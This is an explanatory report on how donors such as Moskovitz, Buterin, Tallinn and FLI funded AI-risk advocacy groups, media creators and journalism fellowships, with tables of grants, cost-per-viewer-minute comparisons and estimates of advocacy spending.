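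A more serious objection was that the campaign could backfire. One reader argued that early warnings about AI had led Elon Musk and others to start OpenAI, and that politicians who learn how powerful AI could become may want it for themselves. ControlAI replied that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were already entrepreneurs or AI researchers and acted as such people usually do, while democratic governments spread decisions among many people and tend to be more cautious. That reply is plausible for Parliament, where the main result so far is a proposed ban, but less convincing for defense ministries, which ControlAI would also have to persuade.

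Another reader thought at least 90 percent of the growth should happen in the United States, because no ban would succeed without that country. ControlAI planned to spend 60 percent of its advertising money there but also wanted to find a few medium-sized countries willing to take the lead. Its results in Canada are some evidence that its method can work in other countries. A single employee there with no policy background met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and ControlAI says this work led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified at the hearings, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI.

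### MIRI spends its research reserves

Until about 2022, MIRI worked mainly on the technical problem of building very powerful AI safely. It came to believe that nobody would solve it in time, and in 2024 it made warning people its priority. It now has a communications team and a governance team, which drafts treaties and advises officials. It still does a little technical research.

MIRI could afford the change because of money it had received earlier. Large gifts of cryptocurrency helped raise its revenue to $25.6 million in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so its 2021 revenue could cover three to five years of work. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2025.

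MIRI probably couldn't have paid for the change with new grants. It spent $6,508,701 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2026), which takes the figure from MIRI's tax return. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $54,000 for MIRI that year, less than 1 percent of that spending. Without savings, MIRI would have had to convince a large funder that an organization of mathematicians and computer scientists should write for the general public. Its savings let it do the work first and ask for money afterwards.

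Donors who had given for technical research had no say in this, and some may have disliked it. MIRI did not know how many of them would support the new work.

The exact cost of the change is hard to determine because MIRI has published a breakdown only of its 2026 budget. MIRI's fundraising appeal (2025) projected spending of about $7.1 million in 2025 and $8 million in 2026. The 2026 plan included $3.2 million for outreach ($2 million for staff and $1.2 million for projects), $2.3 million for research, which includes most of the governance work, and $2.6 million for running the organization. With a proportional share of those running costs, outreach would come to about $4.7 million, more than half the budget. The communications team had about seven full-time employees, including the institute's president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

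### The book

Most of the communications work in 2025 went into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September. The book argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and that countries must therefore agree to stop its development. MIRI released a draft treaty alongside it.

The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI reported that ranking, which depends on what else people bought that week, but not the number of copies sold. *The New Yorker* included the book among the best of the year so far. Some journalists called it essential, while others dismissed it. Its endorsers included former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, actress Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon, and Yoshua Bengio. Bannon and Bengio also signed FLI's October 2025 statement.

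MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it, had warned that they would probably never make any money from it. The book did bring MIRI free publicity. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, on Sam Harris's podcast and with Hank Green, among others, and MIRI says these interviews drew millions of views.

MIRI thought it was too early to assess the effect on policy. It said its meetings with officials were going better than a year earlier, and that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. MIRI made both claims while asking for donations, and the members of Congress may just have been polite.

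In its appeal, ControlAI praised the book but used it as an example of work that can't be repeated with more money, because "you can't publish a book every week." An extra $1 million would pay for more ControlAI advisers and advertisements, but it wouldn't produce another bestseller for MIRI. MIRI had partly reached the same conclusion, and for 2026 it planned to make less new material and help other people use what it already had. It has also started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

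### The fundraiser

MIRI wants to keep two years of spending in reserve, which is $16 million at its annual budget of $8 million. It expected to finish 2025 with $10 million, so in December it set out to raise the other $6 million. It sought $4.4 million from donors, and SFF would match the first $1.6 million of that dollar for dollar.

Donors gave $1,802,437, about 41 percent of their target. Almost a third of it arrived on December 31. The match brought the total to $3.4 million. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI called the fundraiser its largest ever and suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices had reduced donations.

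SFF listed $215,000 of its award to MIRI as a speculation grant, but MIRI counted the full award as matching funds. This is consistent with SFF's announcement, which said that about $880,000 of earlier speculation grants in the round also depended on matching. If MIRI's grant was one of them, SFF gave restraint groups no unconditional money in its 2025 round.

The match seems to have encouraged people to give. In MIRI's first count in January, donations were just over the $1.6 million needed to claim the full match, and MIRI says many people gave in the last days to help it reach that amount.

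MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62 percent of the money raised, and 195 new ones. Returning donors gave about $7,200 each on average, and new donors about $3,500. At least some people who had funded MIRI's mathematical research were willing to fund its public warnings too, though MIRI did not say how many earlier donors had stopped giving.

Two much larger gifts followed. In January an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Soon afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

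| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 18% |
| About 350 donors in December | $1,802,437 | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,607,000 | 10% |

MIRI says these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. The gifts and the $10 million it already had would together cover a little over three years at its 2026 budget.

### Moskovitz's change of direction

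Moskovitz's gift is the largest known donation to a restraint group in these years, about 14 times what FLI's 2025 program gave the two pause groups. He made it months after telling Stratechery that he had not signed the pause letter. MIRI credits the money to him personally and does not mention Coefficient Giving, so the gift isn't evidence that Coefficient Giving's staff had changed their minds. But by 2026 their main donor was willing to be named as a donor to an organization that wants to halt the work of Anthropic, a company he had invested in.

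He has given no public reason. The book may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted to support the treaty research more than the publicity. MIRI was also a safer choice than a protest network. It had existed for 25 years, Open Philanthropy had funded its earlier research, and a small group of employees speaks for it. A donor worried about being blamed for what grantees do can at least read Yudkowsky and Soares's writing before giving. His gift is therefore weak evidence that PauseAI could get money from him, but it undermines any explanation of his earlier caution that assumes he would never fund Anthropic's opponents.

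### Who can change the message

MIRI has the safer finances. Moskovitz supplied most of its new money, but he gave enough at once that MIRI could disagree with him for several years before needing another gift. PauseAI had no such reserve and was short of money again within a year of announcing FLI's support. MIRI's hundreds of smaller donors would not replace Moskovitz, since their December gifts would cover less than three months of its budget.

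If MIRI, a charity, uses the spending formula, it could spend up to $550,000 of an $8 million budget on lobbying, including up to $137,500 on urging the public to contact legislators. A book that calls for a treaty in general terms would normally not count as lobbying. ControlAI's American arm, a 501(c)(4), has no such limit.

The politicians ControlAI wants to persuade limit its message at least as much as its donors do. They have to defend any statement they sign to voters and party leaders, which is a reason for ControlAI to start with regulation. MIRI doesn't need anyone's signature to publish a book with "everyone dies" in the title. ControlAI's internal rules are stricter than the statement suggests, since staff treat time spent on subjects such as job losses as a failure. ControlAI has also been willing to offend funders, and its published plan devotes over 500 words to criticizing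 Open Philanthropy, according to Transformer.

Outsiders can't tell how dependent ControlAI is on any one donor. Its appeal was aimed at institutions and people who could give at least $100,000, and it said it had no way to accept smaller gifts. One reader thought a mass movement should collect $10 to $20 a month from hundreds of thousands of people, for the money and for democratic legitimacy. ControlAI says about 2 percent of its email subscribers contact a lawmaker when asked. If the same share of 200,000 subscribers gave $15 a month, it would receive $720,000 a year. Fewer would probably give money than send an email, but even half that amount would pay for the three advisers who ran the British campaign.

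## Grants for video creators and journalists

ControlAI sponsored videos and gave viewers a tool for writing to their representatives, so its media spending had an obvious political purpose. Other funders mostly paid for media that explained or reported on the danger of AI without calling for a pause or a ban.

| Project | Funder | Known amount | Demand made to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep The Future Human contest | FLI | Over $100,000 in prizes | Prevent superintelligence |
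| Digital Media Accelerator | FLI | – | Up to the creator |
| HitRecord | FLI | – | None stated |
| AI Narrative Project | FLI | $250,000 | None stated |
| Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | $2,785,000 | Write to lawmakers, in a video made with ControlAI |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | None |

Open Philanthropy, under its old and new names, supplied about $26 million for the last two projects. None of its known grants went to a pause group. It seems to have been willing to help people learn about AI risk as long as it didn't have to back a particular remedy.

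### FLI's creators and storytellers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses its Digital Media Accelerator to pay people who already have an audience, preferably those who will keep talking about AI risk in their regular output. It also considers single ideas that could reach new audiences. FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* lists possible projects, including a YouTube explainer series, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter about safety research and a podcast on progress toward artificial general intelligence.

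FLI doesn't require creators to call for a ban, but it introduces the program by arguing that companies are racing to build something they cannot control and that people should build controllable tools instead. In September 2026, it prioritized three subjects: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, harms and incidents caused by advanced AI, and ways that humans could lose control. A creator could cover all three without mentioning a law, but a video arguing that the risk is exaggerated would be hard to fit under any of them.

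FLI does not name the Accelerator's recipients on its program page. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) compares video channels. In the comments below it, one reader described Siliconversations as an FLI-funded channel with about 2 million views on AI safety, but didn't say whether the money came from the Accelerator.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also funded mainstream entertainment. Its grant to HitRecord, Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company, supports film and television projects meant to help the public understand the opportunities and risks of AI. FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists $250,000 for Romain Vakilitabar to work with PopShift, Metagov and RadicalXChange to get storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. Neither grant description mentions a pause.

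### Open Philanthropy's animators

Rational Animations makes animated explainers for YouTube. Marcus Abramovitch, a donor who also directs grants through Manifund, found $2.785 million in grants to the channel from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund. The channel then told him that its grants came to $4,395,132, so the lists he had searched were missing about $1.2 million, more than a quarter of the total.

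Rational Animations later made a video with ControlAI that led some viewers to email their representatives. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy influenced the video, but funding a channel's general work can help a campaign that the funder would not have paid for directly.

### The price of a minute's attention

Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund wanted a measure that would let donors compare channels, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. They had some stake in the results, since AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and Manifund might start a fellowship for creators, as Chen wrote in their version for its newsletter, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*

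Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing by the cost gives minutes per dollar. The cost includes creators' unpaid time, valued at a market salary, and income from advertising or sponsors reduces it. The three weights are matters of judgment:

- **Qa, the audience.** A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1. Influential or talented viewers count for more, and most channels should fall between 1 and 10.
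- **Qf, fidelity.** This is the value of a minute of the video compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety online for about ten years.
- **Qm, alignment.** This runs from −1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to the one the donor most wants to spread.

Because of the third weight, donors with different politics will get different answers. Abramovitch gave the example of a donor who mainly wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and who might weight a video calling for a pause at only 0.5. A donor who wants a pause above all would weight the same video at 1 and rate it twice as cost-effective.

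Miles's own channel shows how the calculation works. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes, and that ten years of work had cost $1 million. He gave the audience a weight of 12, and the other two weights were effectively 1:

- 31.6 million × 12 = 379 million adjusted minutes
- 379 million ÷ $1 million = 379 adjusted minutes per dollar

He estimated that good channels generally produced 150 to 300. He calculated that a dollar would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes if spent promoting existing videos on YouTube, and 10 if spent paying people the average global wage to watch. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 minutes, or 24 after tripling for a mostly American audience.

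Much of Miles's advantage comes from the weight of 12. Without it, his channel produced 31.6 minutes per dollar, about four times as many as advertising. Abramovitch chose the weight after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they knew. Nearly all named Miles first, and a few said he was part of the reason they worked in the field. But Abramovitch had found most of these people at a San Francisco workspace and a social event, where interest in AI safety was probably much more common than among viewers in general.

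Miles then corrected the other inputs, saying that he had received only about $300,000, according to an AI search tool, and that people had watched about 143.7 million minutes of his videos, including those he made for Computerphile, a larger channel. Both corrections together give about 5,750 adjusted minutes per dollar, 15 times the first estimate. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Keeping the $1 million cost and changing only the minutes gives about 1,720 adjusted minutes per dollar. Neither figure seems to include what Computerphile spent.

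The results depend as much on the choice of unit as on the data. Michael Dickens, the donor who had supported PauseAI US, used Abramovitch's spreadsheet to calculate simple views per dollar. The costs below are Abramovitch's figures, some of which changed as creators sent corrections.

| Channel | Cost | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Trazzi's TikTok | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 for one video | 36 |
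| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, with $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1,000,000 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4,395,132 | 5 |

TikTok clips do best by views per dollar because a view of a few seconds counts as much as a view of half an hour. Rational Animations ranked ninth of ten channels by views per dollar and eighth by minutes watched per dollar, whether or not the minutes were weighted for quality. It ranked low mainly because it spent more than the other nine channels combined.

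Trazzi objected to the estimate for his clips, saying people had watched 4.15 million minutes. At Abramovitch's preferred cost of $26,000, that comes to 160 unadjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. Trazzi also thought the combined quality weight should be 1 instead of 0.1, so the two men could still have disagreed by a factor of ten about the value of the minutes even after agreeing on how many there were.

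### Minutes watched and minds changed

Dickens thought a viewer's hundredth minute probably mattered far less than the first, so counting minutes would favor long videos. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a clip shorter than a minute, while longer videos and books do change what people do. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, cited advertising prices as evidence, saying that long videos earn roughly 10 to 100 times as much per view as short clips. Those prices are a reasonable guide to whether viewers will buy a product, but not necessarily to whether they will believe an argument about extinction.

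A more basic problem is that YouTube doesn't measure whether someone who watched a whole video was unconvinced by it or already agreed with it. Several readers wanted to count actions instead. Trazzi gave the example of a Siliconversations video about emailing representatives, which led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. ControlAI's video with the much larger channel Rational Animations produced fewer emails. Trazzi thought this was because Siliconversations spent the entire video urging people to write.

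Judged by the emails they prompt, videos that ask for something specific work better than videos that describe the danger and add a link. But counting emails favors videos with an easy request and leaves out viewers who change careers three years later. The emails also have limited political value. In Britain, ControlAI needed at least 1,000 emails for each politician it won over that way, and at that rate 2,000 emails would win over two at most.

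Surveys come closer to measuring belief. The founder of Existential Risk Observatory said that in his group's surveys of people exposed to its media work, an average of 22 percent lastingly changed their minds about whether AI threatens human existence. He estimated that the group had changed 1.8 million minds in total. The percentage is more useful than the total, which relied mostly on publications' circulation figures. He admitted these might be too high, and many people who receive a newspaper never read a given article.

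The comparison also included only channels that had lasted long enough to be noticed. A donor who funds ten beginners will pay for several failures, which an average of established channels leaves out. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd that won an FLI contest, raises the same problem. One reader calculated 228 unadjusted minutes per dollar by treating her $20,000 prize as the cost. This makes the film look very cheap because it leaves out the time and money spent by the losing entrants.

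Abramovitch said his estimate shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. Mox, the San Francisco workspace where Chen had considered running a fellowship, still used a similar calculation to advertise a fellowship. Mox proposed paying 20 creators for three months and promised about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. The Frame program chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco from January to March 2026. They made over 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*.

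### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI at established news organizations, which might not otherwise be able to afford a specialist. Its fellows train for three months and then spend nine months in a newsroom, sometimes followed by a second year. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists CBS News, *TIME*, *MIT Technology Review* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism among past hosts. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows earn up to $135,000.

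According to Manifund's grants database, 11 funders gave the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism almost $26 million between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving gave 89 percent of it and Jaan Tallinn 8 percent. FLI gave $150,000, less than 1 percent, and Abramovitch gave $7,500.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Fellows and their editors decide what to publish. Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, regardless of their views.

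The *Washington Examiner*'s *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes its main criticism in its title. The firewalls address only part of this criticism. They can stop a donor from changing an article, but a newsroom with an extra AI reporter will publish more about AI, which benefits donors who want the public to take the subject seriously, even if they never speak to that reporter. The coverage could also be critical of the donors.

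In November 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote that technology reporting was already growing and might not need more investment. He still thought the fellowships could help people at a modest cost.

In October 2026, Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reported that it had committed only about $400,000 over the previous four years, in reporting grants of $1,000 to $20,000 each. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few could reach several million dollars.

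The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR, the American public radio network. Another $250,000 went to NPR's Power and Influence team. Roose said Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through his newsletter Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered. Creative Writing News lists Newton on the panel that judges Tarbell's smaller reporting grants. There is no evidence that he helped choose his own show, but Tarbell should explain who chose it because the connection is so close.

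*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists Tarbell's priorities, which include scrutiny of leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, jobs, and developments in China. A pause is not among them. Another topic, AI's "transformative potential", could produce quite favorable stories. Whether Tarbell also funds investigations of the AI safety donors who spent heavily on the 2026 midterms would be a good test of its independence.

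OpenAI has also given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years (Tofel (2026), *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*). Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, generally opposes vetting donors for their politics. He thinks a newsroom that bans some donors invites doubts about whether it can cover them fairly, and appears to endorse those it accepts. His argument would also justify accepting Tarbell's money, provided readers know about it.

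### Who told the audience

FLI requires every creator it funds to disclose the funding in a way that suits the platform. Without a list of recipients, viewers can't check whether creators comply. ControlAI doesn't say which of its collaborations it paid for.

Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000, but it only asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. At least one newsroom, NBC, did so, telling readers that Tarbell, which paid the reporter's salary, received some of its money from FLI. The disclosure was accurate, but readers could not have learned from FLI's name alone who provided most of the money.

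Transformer, a Tarbell project, gives funders no editorial role, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. When it covered the protest groups in November 2025, it also disclosed its funding ties to FLI and Coefficient Giving right after mentioning each organization.

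## Which messages the money amplified

The Tarbell Center and Rational Animations, which do not normally ask their audiences to support a particular policy, together received far more money than PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are known to have raised. The table compares them with the campaign groups, but only roughly, because some of the amounts are income and others are spending.

| Group | Demand | Main funder | Approximate money by end of 2025 | Main tactic |
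|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Global pause | FLI | €715,000 raised | Legal protests, letters |
| PauseAI US | Treaty to pause frontier AI | Greg Colbourn, later FLI | $300,000 a year | Local groups, lobbying |
| Stop AI | No artificial general intelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Blockades |
| ControlAI | No superintelligence | Mostly unnamed donors | $2–5 million a year | Briefing politicians, videos |
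| MIRI | Treaty banning large-scale training | Savings from earlier gifts | $13.6 million spent in 2024–25 | Book, draft treaty |
| FLI | Pause, then prohibition | Vitalik Buterin | $8.7 million on media and marketing, 2023–25 | Open letters, advertising |
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | Audits and emergency powers | Private donors, SFF | $2 million in total | Meetings in Congress |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Safety laws, chip security | SFF | $3 million from SFF | Lobbying |
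| Encode | State and federal safety bills | SFF, FLI | $566,000 from SFF, plus an FLI grant | Lobbying, youth organizing |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Bipartisan AI rules | Open Philanthropy | $3 million grant | Lobbying |
| Rational Animations | Usually none | Open Philanthropy | $4.4 million in grants | Videos |
| Tarbell Center | None | Open Philanthropy | Up to $26 million, including some 2026 money | Journalism |

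MIRI and FLI could spend much more on calls for restraint than the protest groups could, but no grantmaker had chosen that message for them. Buterin gave FLI its fortune two years before the pause letter, and MIRI's savings came from people who had paid for technical research. Much of the money behind the best-known calls for restraint therefore came from donors who had never agreed to support such calls.

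Advocates of regulation had more potential funders than groups calling for a pause or ban, and the gap grew in 2026. Public First Action, which Anthropic backs, announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The $15 million is about 18 times what PauseAI had raised in total by the end of 2025.

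### Which grantmakers pay for lobbying

In September 2025, the former CAIP researcher who reviewed the group's closure also went through the public grant lists of the main AI safety funders. The table combines his findings with what the funders told applicants. A dash means the public record is inconclusive.

| Grantmaker | 501(c)(4) lobbying groups | Pause or ban groups |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Yes, but with an "especially high bar" | No known grant to a campaign |
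| SFF | Yes, several times | Small speculation grants, then $1.6 million for MIRI |
| FLI | Rarely, with Encode as an exception | Yes |
| Longview Philanthropy | None listed, but it lists few of its grants | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No known grant | – |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | No known grant | – |
| Founders Pledge | No | – |

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, excludes 501(c)(4) groups from both its AI recommendations and its own fund's grants. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund split off from the Long-Term Future Fund and seems to make grants in much the same way.

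SFF and FLI have both funded lobbying groups and groups that want a pause or a ban, but only SFF has funded lobbying groups several times. FLI usually gives to charities, and Open Philanthropy funds some lobbying but not pause campaigns. A group that wanted to lobby full-time for a pause therefore had to rely mainly on SFF's advisers or on individual donors.

Tax law explains some of this. The former researcher estimated that it puts about 38 percent of American giving off limits to 501(c)(4) groups. Funders' choices about what to build also contributed. He counted more than ten fellowships that train people for AI safety research and none for advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate, but the former researcher thought five to one was closer.

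### The $20 million estimate

The same researcher tried to work out how much AI safety money pays for direct advocacy, meaning mainly 501(c)(4) groups that talk to policymakers. In public grant lists he found less than 2 percent. He expected the real share to be higher, because funders don't report every grant and individuals report none. Someone who knew the funding landscape gave him a best guess of 2.5 percent. He put total AI safety spending at about $800 million a year:

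- Best guess: 2.5% × $800 million = $20 million
- Lowest: 1% × $400 million = $4 million
- Highest: 15% × $2 billion = $300 million

The low and high figures use his own ranges, and the highest is 75 times the lowest. He was 90 percent confident that the share lay between 1 and 15 percent. He gave no confidence level for the total.

The two inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and an estimate is as likely to be double the true value as half of it, the product has about a 90 percent chance of falling between $7 million and $170 million, which is still a 24-fold range.

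Public records can narrow it a little more. Coefficient Giving listed about $400 million in AI safety grants for 2025, and SFF and FLI bring the total to roughly $450 million, so the bottom of his range for the whole field is too low. For advocacy, SFF recommended about $1.8 million for three lobbying groups that year, Open Philanthropy's grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation was worth $1.5 million a year, and ControlAI probably spent $2 million to $5 million. Together these come to about $5 million to $8 million. If the true figure was $20 million, more than half of it came from sources that these records don't show, which is possible because many donors want privacy. The $300 million figure is very hard to believe, because it would equal three-quarters of everything Coefficient Giving listed.

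The estimate counts only direct advocacy, so it also leaves out most of what the public sees, including FLI's advertising, MIRI's book and Tarbell's reporters. A donor could accept the 2.5 percent figure and still think the field spends plenty on persuasion.

### Rethink Priorities' review

In 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in effective altruism, commissioned a review of the field from Michael Dickens, the donor who had supported PauseAI US. Dickens covered 34 areas of work and identified 77 organizations. He found that work to get safety ideas adopted, such as drafting laws and briefing officials, received less than 10 percent as much money as research.

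That figure is compatible with the 2.5 percent estimate but much looser. If all AI safety money went to either research or adoption, and adoption received 10 percent as much as research, adoption's share would be one-eleventh of the total, or about $73 million out of $800 million. Neither number is a careful measurement. Dickens wrote that he had made no serious attempt to compare the amounts, and he relied partly on Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates.

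He had other reasons to be modest. He had no background in policy, spent three months on the review, and spent only an hour on some subjects that could have filled a doctoral dissertation. He also favored a moratorium, though he said his top recommendations didn't depend on it. In Philosophical Multicore's *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (2025), a newsletter post announcing the review, he stressed that the beliefs in it were his own.

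His lists of who does what are more useful than his ratios. He found seven organizations that talked to policymakers about extinction in particular:

- Center for AI Safety, with its Action Fund
- ControlAI
- Encode
- Good Ancestors, in Australia
- MIRI
- Palisade Research
- PauseAI US

Some of them had at most one full-time person for this work. Many other groups lobbied on AI, but mostly about smaller dangers. He found even fewer organizations writing bills. He could name three, including CAIP, which had already closed. He thought only the Global AI Risks Initiative was directly pressing governments for an international treaty, while FLI, MIRI and the two PauseAI groups were working toward one less directly.

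Dickens also noticed that AI risk groups testifying before Congress discussed other dangers but rarely mentioned misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. He thought this was a mistake. In his view, telling people only that AI will be powerful makes them want to build it first, whereas a misaligned AI is dangerous no matter who builds it.

### Did grants soften the demands?

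The testimony suggests that groups tone down their message, but it doesn't show whether they do so for donors or for lawmakers, because a group that testifies needs both to take it seriously.

In the cases with a clear record, the audience shaped the message more than the funders did. CAIP talked about audits because congressional staff stopped listening when it mentioned a pause. ControlAI asked British politicians for regulation first and for a ban later. FLI had its own money and no outside funder to please when it chose the phrase "commonsense regulation" for its American advertising.

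PauseAI US kept asking for a treaty after receiving a grant from FLI's 2025 program, and another grant in the program funded work to make an international moratorium seem normal. The program mostly ruled out general support, which could have pushed grantees toward milder demands, but it didn't have that effect in these cases. FLI also widened the range of messages, because most of the 14 funded projects belonged to groups that wanted something other than a pause, such as protection for voice actors. Those groups generally had these demands already, and FLI's money amplified the demands without changing them.

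Funders had a stronger effect by determining which groups could keep operating. CAIP closed, and in late 2024 PauseAI US was months from shrinking to one person. PauseAI had almost no paid staff until it received FLI's grant. When groups like these lack money, the public hears less of their demands, even if the demands stay the same.

The same thing can happen before a group exists. If someone wants to start an AI safety organization and knows that the largest funder has never supported a pause campaign, they have good reason to start a research institute instead. Nobody records the campaigns that were never started, so this effect could be large and leave almost no evidence.

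### The statement against Anthropic

Self-censorship leaves little trace either, since a group that keeps quiet to protect its income usually won't admit it. One episode comes close to a test. On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI, or AI that builds better versions of itself, while racing to build it first, and they conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company."

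The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the Center as one member of the coalition, but Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that the Center organized it. The Center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its scaling policy in February. Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

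Some AI safety groups reportedly supported the statement in private but feared losing funding if they signed it. The fear is reasonable, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity and many groups hope for gifts from its employees.

Financial ties to Anthropic's investors did not stop several people from signing. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, signed months after Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million. Max Tegmark, who also signed, chairs FLI, where Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is a director. The Center's lobbying arm received about $4 million between 2023 and 2025 from grant programs that Tallinn largely finances.

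But MIRI has about three years of spending in the bank, and FLI has an endowment. A group with three months of money takes a much bigger risk by signing, even if nobody has threatened it. The list of signatories is therefore consistent with the reported fear, and it suggests that financial reserves protect a group's independence more than having no Anthropic investors among its donors does.

Others may have stayed away because they wanted to keep working with Anthropic's researchers, or because they thought it odd to single out one company when its rivals were racing too. Without names, no one can say how many groups stayed away because of money.

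### Demands that survived without money

Funding does not seem to have decided what groups asked for, since the poorest were not the first to moderate their demands. PauseAI called for a global pause for more than two years with less than €300,000. Stop AI, which had no known institutional support, demanded an end to work on artificial general intelligence. MIRI turned to public warnings before it had raised money for them.

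These examples show that a determined group can keep its demand, though with difficulty. PauseAI relied on a leader who also ran a company. MIRI could adopt its new message only because it already had plenty of money.

Differences in groups' skill also make funders' preferences hard to infer. Dickens cites *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), which found that most factors couldn't predict which lobbying campaigns would succeed. One of the best predictors was how many of a campaign's lobbyists had previously made policy in government. By that standard, Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by a former congressman, was more likely to succeed than CAIP, so a funder could prefer it without caring that its demands were milder.

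However, people who have spent years in Congress tend to make mild demands, because they have learned to ask for what Congress might pass. A funder who looks only for political skill will probably end up funding moderate messages anyway.

### The charge of manufactured concern

Advocates complain that donors gave their campaigns too little money, while their opponents say that donors created the public's fear. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with AI risk. She traces much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, and describes the organizations as a top-down network.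 A total attributed to her map is $2.9 billion.

Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors dominate. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin account for most of the money in the cases above, and PauseAI's donor list shows how little ordinary supporters gave. Campos and Schiff also describe the field as elite-led, unlike mass movements such as environmentalism, and note critics' complaint that it is close to a monoculture.

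The totals are a weaker part of the argument because they depend heavily on what is counted, as Buterin's gift to FLI shows.

| What someone might count | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions FLI recorded in 2021, almost all from Buterin | $670.5 million |
| What the gift probably raised after losses on sales | $457–547 million |
| FLI's transfers to affiliated bodies in December 2022 | $368 million |
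| FLI's grants, 2023–2025 | $43.2 million |
| FLI's grants to PauseAI and PauseAI US | about $700,000 |

Each row is accurate on its own, but adding the gift to the transfers counts the same money twice. Most of that money is probably still in an endowment and so has not been spent on persuading anyone.

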